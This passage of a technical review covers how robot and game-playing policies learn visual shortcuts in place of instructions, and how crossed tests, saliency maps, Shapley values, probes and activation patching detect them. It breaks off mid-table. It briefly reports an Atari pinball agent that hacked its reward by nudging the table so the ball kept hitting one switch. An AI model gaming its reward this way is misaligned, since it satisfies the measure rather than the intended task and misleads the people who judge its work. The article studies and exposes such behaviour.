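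*LangForce* (2026) found that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of model with instructions. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore almost no evidence that a policy uses its instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that leading models, when given a less familiar instruction for a scene, often carried out a well-practised task instead.

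*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the way laboratories assemble robot data. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of more than a million robot recordings, combines datasets that different groups gathered separately. Each dataset tends to have few scenes and viewpoints, and the datasets seldom overlap. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, three policies trained on the collection consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from another.

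To see how separation creates a correlation, take two datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. Within each dataset, task and viewpoint are independent. Xing and colleagues measure the correlation in the combined data by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. They show that it equals

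4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of the tasks and viewpoints in both datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the value falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from, however, and so narrows eight possible tasks down to four.

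Overlap between the datasets can remove that information. The researchers derive an upper limit that reaches zero when the overlap is complete, but this holds only if the shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both datasets. Suppose task A and viewpoint A each make up 90 percent of one dataset and 10 percent of the other. The overlap is complete, but 82 percent of the recordings from viewpoint A still show task A.

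### Experiments with separated datasets

Xing and colleagues then built pairs of small datasets in the LIBERO simulator, where a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. Each dataset paired a range of viewpoints with particular bowl positions and the matching instructions. They trained three kinds of policy on this data, including π0, a vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets, and tested them with the viewpoints swapped.

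All three policies had depended completely on the viewpoint, but each had at least some success in the swapped test when the viewpoints within each dataset were more varied or the two ranges were closer together. The policies stopped relying on the shortcut before they mastered the task. More bowl positions also helped every policy except the one that received no instructions.

Adding variety can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but shared none between tasks, one model's success in the swapped test dropped to zero, because each new viewpoint was another reliable sign of the task.

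They repeated the experiment on a physical robot arm. π0 trained on 20 demonstrations of picking up a tissue bag, recorded by a left camera, and 20 of picking up a snack bag, recorded by a right camera. Both bags were always on the table. Human observers scored each test attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
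|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though the right camera's recordings still never showed the robot picking up the tissue bag. This is a little surprising, because a policy could have fitted every recording by using the instruction only to recognise the third object and still using the viewpoint to choose between the bags. The new data made the instruction more useful without requiring the policy to use it for the original tasks.

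Generated images can save engineers from collecting new data, but *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* warns that too much synthetic video can destabilise training. It reports that using a measure of the combined data's coherence to choose the proportion of synthetic video improved success in changed surroundings by over 54 percent.

Xing and colleagues did not identify the shortcuts that policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment collection. Their experiments show that the collection's structure can produce shortcuts, but not how much of the failure of policies trained on it is due to those shortcuts.

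### The crossed test

Swapping the viewpoints is an example of a crossed test, which *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) defines in general terms. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test pairs the instruction for task A with cue B, and the instruction for task B with cue A. A policy that follows the cue instead of the instruction will do the wrong task.

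The shortcut rate is the share of all crossed runs in which the policy attempts the task that matches the cue. A run can't count as both a success and a shortcut, but it can be neither, for example if the robot reaches for the correct object and drops it. The shortcut rate is therefore more informative than a drop in success, which could come from simple confusion.

The researchers used two LIBERO tasks filmed from very different viewpoints and trained each model three times. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is for ordinary training and the second is for training with task scrubbing, their proposed remedy.

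| Model | Success with the usual pairings | Success when crossed | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 → 69 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 |
| π0.5 | 66 → 45 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 |
| MiniVLA | 50 → 44 | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 |
| SmolVLA | 62 → 74 | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 → 66 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 |

After ordinary training, π0 followed the viewpoint in almost every crossed run. SmolVLA rarely succeeded either, but it never went for the wrong bowl position. SmolVLA-V1, which differs from SmolVLA only in using an older vision-language model, had a shortcut rate of 45 percent when trained on the same demonstrations. Shortcuts therefore depend on the model as well as the data. The 45 percent is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers counted a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong position when it first closed. A policy that closed its gripper aimlessly could also have a substantial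 shortcut rate.

In a second simulator, the robot had to place a cube on a left or a right mat, and each side was paired with a background colour. Four of the five models succeeded in at least 90 percent of runs with the usual pairings. When the pairings were swapped, those four placed the cube on the side usually paired with the background colour in every run.

### Making the cue harder to use

Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the model's image features. Training improves the classifier but also changes the visual part of the model to make the classifier fail. A weight *w* sets how much making the classifier fail counts relative to learning the actions.

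This resembles Wen and colleagues' remedy, but after training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues argue that it works because the features keep shifting during training, which makes the instruction a steadier guide to the task.

Scrubbing did not always work. One of the three π0.5 policies still had a shortcut rate of about 90 percent, and π0.5 also did worse with the usual pairings. The method needs a task label for every demonstration, and the experiments involved only two tasks at a time. Gerigk and colleagues also chose *w* for each model partly based on results in crossed runs. Engineers who don't already know the cue can't do that, and there is still no reliable way to choose *w* without crossed runs.

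A policy can still rely on a shortcut after it is made to depend more on its instructions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement instead of guiding the arm to the object in view. Such a policy could pass a crossed test as long as the objects stayed where they were in training. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposes running a policy with and without the instruction and amplifying the difference, but *Seeing Is Not Reaching* points out that this difference combines both effects of the instruction. Its own method strengthens the effect that locates the object and suppresses the one that retrieves a movement. Moving the named object while keeping the instruction the same would show whether the arm is guided by the object's location or by a retrieved movement.

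### From a simulator to a physical robot

A simulator lets researchers precisely separate the cue from the task and repeat the test hundreds of times. But a policy trained in a simulator is usually not the one that will control the physical robot, so the test mainly shows what a model tends to learn from data with a given structure.

Gerigk and colleagues also trained SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 on demonstrations from a physical robot that places a cup to the left or right. When both the cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated the side, SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in every run with the usual pairings and followed the cues in every crossed run, which is consistent with its behaviour in the second simulator. SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero in both simulators but 27.5 percent on the physical robot. The cues were also different, so the gap may not be due to the simulators.

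A policy trained on real recordings may also fail in a simulator because the simulated images look unfamiliar. The policies that went for the Coke can were tested this way, but a shortcut still explains their consistent choice of a task from another dataset better than confusion does. For a later experiment on swapping objects between scenes, Xing and colleagues retrained π0 on recordings from the simulator to avoid the mismatch.

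Physical tests tend to include few runs, because each one takes time and someone has to reset the scene. With scrubbing, SmolVLA showed no shortcuts in 40 crossed runs with the cup and towel, but its true shortcut rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Each physical condition also had only one trained policy. In simulation, one in three π0.5 policies kept its shortcut despite scrubbing, so one physical policy's success is limited evidence that another trained the same way would succeed.

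## Maps of what the agent looks at

Engineers can run a crossed test only after someone suspects a cue. Importance maps are meant to help people find cues to test. A map scores each part of an input by how much it matters for the policy's action, and a person can look for high scores on parts that should be irrelevant.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) showed that maps of what an agent looks at can reveal its reliance on a spurious cue. The researchers added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightness of these pixels indicated the action an expert agent would probably take. Some agents learned to imitate the expert from these frames, while control agents learned from frames with random hint pixels. All of them reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups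 apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games.

The researchers had planted this shortcut, so they knew where to look. How well a map reveals an unknown shortcut depends partly on how its scores are calculated.

### Gradients and blurred patches

The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

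Here xᵢ could be the brightness of one pixel and f(x) the policy's score for moving up. Gradients are quick to compute, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that changing pixels in the direction of the gradient tends to produce images that would never occur in the game. Gradients also measure only the effect of tiny changes. A very confident policy may barely respond to a slight change in any pixel, even if moving the ball would reverse its action.

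A method called Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline input *b*, often a black image, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black object always scores zero, however much the policy depends on it.

Greydanus and colleagues blur one patch of the frame at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes:

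I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

S = ½ ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²

*I* is the original frame and *B* is a blurred copy. *M* is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades out around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. ℓ is the policy's raw action scores, before it converts them to probabilities. The researchers calculate S at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 patches for an 80-by-80-pixel frame.

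A high S does not necessarily mean that the action depends on the patch. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for up and 0 for down, so the policy moves up with probability 0.88. If blurring a patch changes the scores to 1 and 1, S is 1 and both moves become equally likely. If it changes them to 3 and 1, S is also 1, but the probabilities stay the same. The researchers used raw scores because these gave sharper maps.

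A low S is ambiguous too. Blurring the ball may change little if the policy can use the opponent's paddle instead, as in tests that change one proxy at a time. Memory causes a similar problem. One Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95 percent of the time, yet as the ball approached, its map highlighted little besides its own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is predictable. But their method blurs only the latest frame, and this agent has a memory, so it could also have been using the ball's position in earlier frames.

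### Shapley values

Shapley values address the problem of features that can stand in for each other by hiding them in every possible combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the *n* features of the input, and the winnings are the policy's output:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set *C* of features that excludes feature *i*, and v(C) is the policy's output when only the features in *C* are known. φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature *i* is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one by one. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so the common software method SHAP approximates the values from a sample of subsets, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

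A policy needs a complete input, so v(C) needs a definition for when some features are unknown. The conditional version averages the policy's output over situations where the known features have their current values. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete".

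### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a policy receives two numbers that are always equal and average zero. It outputs the second number and ignores the first. On the current input, both are 10.

| Known features | Output, conditional version | Output, interventional version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 10 | 0 |
| Second only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The versions differ in the second row. In the conditional version, if the first number is 10, the second is too, so the expected output is 10. The interventional version draws the second number separately, and that number averages zero.

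With two features, each Shapley value is the average of two changes, one for each order. The first feature's conditional value is

½ (10 − 0) + ½ (10 − 10) = 5

and the second feature's is the same. The interventional values are 0 for the first feature and 10 for the second, which matches what the policy uses.

A policy that used only the first number would also get conditional values of 5 and 5. Nearly the same happens with the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, whose heights have a correlation of 0.996. If we put both heights on the same scale, assume a linear relationship and set both to 10, a policy that follows the ball gets 5.02 for the ball and 4.98 for the opponent. A policy that follows the opponent gets the reverse. That difference is too small to see on a map. Conditional values show which features carry information about the action, and a good proxy carries almost as much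 as the feature the policy uses.

The interventional version has to run the policy on combinations that never occur, such as 10 and −5, so it has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs as experiments in changed environments.

### Readable boundaries from Shapley values

SILVER, a framework that Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values to build a readable copy of a policy. The original handled simple tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Atari games:

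1. They run the trained policy for 1,000 episodes. A network compresses the frames into 16 numbers.
2. They calculate the Shapley values of these 16 features in each situation.
3. They sort the situations into clusters with similar Shapley values, one cluster for each action.
4. For every pair of clusters, they find a situation about equally far from both centres. The policy should be close to switching between two actions there.
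5. They look up the policy's action in each of these boundary situations, then fit a decision tree or a simple formula to the results.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs of actions, so the tree is based on 36 situations. One tree starts by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that their features have no clear meaning, so a reader can follow every step of this tree without learning whether the policy responds to the ghosts or to the score display.

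They define v(C) conditionally, so the calculation accounts for correlations between features, and a proxy shares the credit with the feature that the policy uses. A tree can also differ greatly from the network it copies. In the game RoadRunner, one tree scored higher than its network but chose the same action in only 54.7 percent of situations.

A successor, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), drops the boundary points and fits the readable copy to every situation the policy visited. It uses Shapley values only to explain the result. A tree fitted to thousands of situations should copy the policy's usual behaviour better than one fitted to 36. But all the situations come from ordinary play, so the tree could still rely on different features from the policy.

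### Why a score can fail to reveal dependence

The equal features were a special case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result about methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

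Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole output.

A model with one feature shows how completeness can mislead. If the feature is the brightness of a light, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, its score must be f(1) − f(0).

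- Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The score is 1, although small changes around the present brightness have no effect.
- Model B's output falls from 0 to −1 at half brightness, then climbs back to 0 at full brightness. The score is 0, although small changes around the present brightness have a strong effect.

Someone who wants to know whether the model responds to changes near the present brightness would get the wrong answer both times.

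The theorem covers any rule for using a feature's score to decide between two possible ways the model might behave near the present input. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of detecting a dependence, over all the models that have it. Specificity is its lowest chance of clearing a model that doesn't. For every complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, so no rule beats random guessing in this sense. The result rests on these assumptions:

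- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Linear models do not, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients describe those correctly.
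- The user relies only on the score, with no further knowledge that would narrow down the possible models.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on networks produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked the methods against how much the output varied when one feature was changed by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

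The image result may be less damaging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel. A person looking at a map of Pong wants to know about the ball, which covers several pixels, and the experiment did not test features that large.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to ten pixels that may contain a watermark. With about 20,000 runs, the user would detect a dependence more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best when only a few features are suspected.

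### Checking the maps in the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use maps of what game-playing agents look at. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

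The researchers then tested three such explanations in versions of Breakout and Amidar where they could set the position of every object. They made three kinds of map for agents trained with one standard algorithm.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and strong players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, it weakened when researchers moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the pattern. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The agent may still aim at tunnels in familiar places, since the researchers measured the highlight and not where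 the agent sent the ball.

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Maps for an agent playing it often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, although the display has no effect on the game. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The map had therefore marked a feature that affected the agent's behaviour. But it looked nearly the same under all four changes, while the loss of reward varied. The correlation between the change in the map and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the strength of a highlight was a poor predictor of how badly the agent would do.

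The third explanation came from the impression that enemies in Amidar light up on the map as they approach the player. The researchers found little evidence of this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and the strength of its highlight was weak for all five enemies, and for one of them it was clearly in the opposite direction from what was expected. When the researchers moved the enemies by hand, no correlation was larger than 0.063.

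Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. Greydanus and colleagues had used them this way with a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. Its maps did not highlight the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found no penalty for being caught by one.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The hint pixels and the score display were easy to see, and anyone would find it odd if they mattered. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They classed a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than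 10 percent of the time.

The researchers then ran both kinds of model on images that contained the tag and compared each resulting map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method and model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, model that uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
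| Gradient, normal model | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients, model that uses the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients, normal model | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The maps mark the tag whether or not the model uses it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of the model that used the tag. With the blurred background, the maps did poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

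To simulate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on images without it. The similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, so the maps differed. But no map can highlight a tag that is missing from the image, and a user with a single model has no second map for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and normal models, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can detect unknown shortcuts.

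Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found shortcuts that nobody had suspected. Their maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a model and divides it among the pixels. An older kind of image classifier recognised horses very well, but its maps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a tag named the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out made the classifier much less sure that the picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

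Finding such a case by hand means looking through a great many maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect the groups. For horses it found four:

- maps that highlight the horse and rider
- maps that highlight a source tag in an upright picture
- maps that highlight a source tag in a wide picture
- maps that highlight hurdles and other riding equipment

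SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the image borders. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of any others, and around aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's predictions.

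These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues, whose imagined user saw only images without the tag. SpRAy worked on a collection that contained the tags and borders, and when many pictures share a shortcut, their maps form a group that is easier to notice than any single odd map. In both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' cases, a person still had to recognise what the group had in common, and the researchers confirmed the shortcut by changing the image.

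The researchers applied the same methods to Atari agents. In a pinball game, the maps showed that an agent ignored the flippers. It scored without limit by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch. This is reward hacking more than a shortcut, but the maps helped expose it.

### Whether people can spot a flawed model

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on hint pixels and a control agent. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with maps and answered again.

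| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that relied on hint pixels | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. The maps probably helped, but every student saw the videos without maps first, so some of the gain could come from a second viewing. Thirteen of the 31 students still did not choose the control agent, even though the shortcut was a row of bright dots outside the playing area.

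Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
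|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw explanations rated the spurious model lower than those who saw none, but their median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only when people had both a warning and TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on concepts that the user names. To name the right concept, the user must already suspect it.

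More recent studies of readable copies of policies instead test how well people can follow the copies and how much they trust them. Qian and Zhao gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree and some situations from Ms. Pac-Man, then measured how quickly and accurately they worked out the tree's action and how much they trusted it. Participants could get every answer right and trust the tree completely even if it relied on a shortcut, because the task didn't require them to look for one.

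Another approach replaces the map with an altered picture of the game. Olson and others, whose work Atrey and colleagues mention, use a generative network to produce game situations in which the agent would choose a different action. Comparing the original and altered pictures might show that the agent would stop firing if an enemy were further left, whereas a map can mark the enemy without indicating whether its position, colour or mere presence matters. But a generated picture can change several things at once, and an experimenter would then have to change each one separately in the game to find out which altered the action.

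## Probes and edits inside the network

Importance maps and altered pictures concern a network's input. Between the input and the action, the network computes several layers of numbers, called its internal activity. Researchers can record these numbers to find out what information the network has, and overwrite them to find out how that information affects the action.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that learns to read a feature from this activity. To build one for Pong, a researcher lets the agent play and saves the activity *g* of one layer at every step, together with the ball's true height from the game's memory. A linear probe gives each possible value *k* of the feature a score

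score(k) = wₖ · g

and predicts the value with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights wₖ and leaves the agent's network unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new games.

A powerful probe might compute the ball's height itself from the image information that remains in the layer. A linear probe is too simple to do much of this. Researchers can also check by training the same kind of probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes probes that could read the position in a board game from a trained network but not from a randomly initialised one.

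These checks don't solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose a Pong network kept the opponent's height and discarded the ball's. A probe for the ball's height would still do almost perfectly in ordinary play, where the two heights nearly always match. To find out which height the network kept, the researcher has to test the probe on frames where the two differ.

Even then, an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it to produce its output, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Early layers pass on much of the image before later layers select from it, and in many agents the same layers also feed the critic, which estimates future reward. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a possible example in language models. Probes found features that seemed to predict which animal a model was about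 to name, but changing those features did not have the expected effect. According to the paper, several features might share the role, but it is unlikely that the models were planning the animal in advance.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

Activation patching tests whether the network uses what a probe has found:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one feature, such as the ball's height.
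2. Run the network on the second input and save its activity at one place.
3. Run the network on the first input, but replace the activity at that place with the saved activity.
4. Measure how much the probability of each action changes.

Take an imaginary Pong policy with one unit that holds the ball's height and another that holds the opponent's. The agent's own paddle is at height 80, and the policy moves it up with probability

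P(up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(opponent unit − 80)/10)

A probe can read both heights perfectly, but the ball unit does not appear in the formula. In the first input, the ball and the opponent are both at height 100.

| Activity | Ball unit | Opponent unit | P(up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input, unchanged | 100 | 100 | 0.88 |
| Ball unit from an input with the ball at 60 | 60 | 100 | 0.88 |
| Opponent unit from an input with the opponent at 60 | 100 | 60 | 0.12 |

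Only the opponent unit affects the action. The researcher could have taken both replacement values from a single frame of ordinary play, with the ball and the opponent both at 60, because the network stores the two heights separately. Patching can therefore separate features that always occur together in the environment, unless the network has merged them into one number.

The action could also change because the edit disturbed the network, so the test needs controls. Swapping in activity from an input where the feature has the same value should leave the action unchanged, and an equally large change in a random direction should have less effect than the original edit. In a game, the researcher also has to let play continue, because a changed action alters the situations that later decisions depend on, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* notes.

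A cruder edit, ablation, sets part of the activity to zero. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Pong agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights. In a version of the game without randomness, only one to three of the 64 neurons in the next layer were active, and ablating them lowered the score to −21, the minimum. Because the other neurons were nearly silent, this removed almost all the policy's information about the screen. The result doesn't show whether the active neurons encoded the height of the ball or of the opponent's paddle, but with so few neurons, a researcher could patch each one to find out.

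### Removing obstacles from a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, an early study of this kind, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited a network that played CoinRun. They made importance maps for one of its hidden layers and grouped the results into a few features. Some seemed to detect particular objects, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

The researchers then tested two of these features by removing them. If *v* is a feature's direction in the layer's activity *h*, the edit subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

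h′ = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

They built this into the weights of the next layer and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed because of each obstacle.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
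| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the agent's other abilities intact. This is good evidence that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. The second edit was less precise, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

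The agent still avoided many buzzsaws it would have hit if they had been invisible, so the network must have another way to detect them. Repeating the edit never made the agent more than about half blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

Finding a coin detector in such a network would not show that the agent is heading for the coin. Similar agents mostly ignored the coin once researchers moved it. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the end of the level should raise the predicted chance of success by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both calculations give the same answer in ordinary levels.

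Hilton and colleagues also found that varied training made features easier to recognise. They trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers scored how understandable each network's features were. The average score was 20 percent for networks trained on 100 levels and 84 percent for those trained on 100,000. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level takes. The scoring was subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their explanation "highly unproven". If it is right, features are hardest to read after narrow training, which is also when shortcuts are most likely.

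### Redirecting a maze network

The second early study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examined a network with a known shortcut. The network was one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese always near the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted which it would do in 82.4 percent of cases, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would go to the cheese. The closer the cheese was to the point where the two paths split, the more likely the agent was to go to it.

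The activity halfway through the network consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked through them and found 11 with high values at the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the point where the paths split. It changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

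The researchers could also steer the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to 5.5. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. On small mazes without cheese, the edited agent took each step towards the chosen square with an average probability of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised this to 0.695. Putting cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

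A network can thus represent the intended feature, use it, and still follow a shortcut in many mazes. Someone who found only the cheese channels might have concluded that the agent was simply looking for cheese. Mini and colleagues also built an edit from the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

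### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. A good player has to think ahead, but an agent might succeed with a large collection of rules of thumb instead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that was not designed to plan. Its network has a memory and performs three rounds of computation before each move, but has no separate model of the game. For every square, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Its only input was the 32 numbers that the layer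 holds for that square.

The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was still improving its plan.

To test whether the plan affected the agent's moves, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size. The table shows success rates.

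| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
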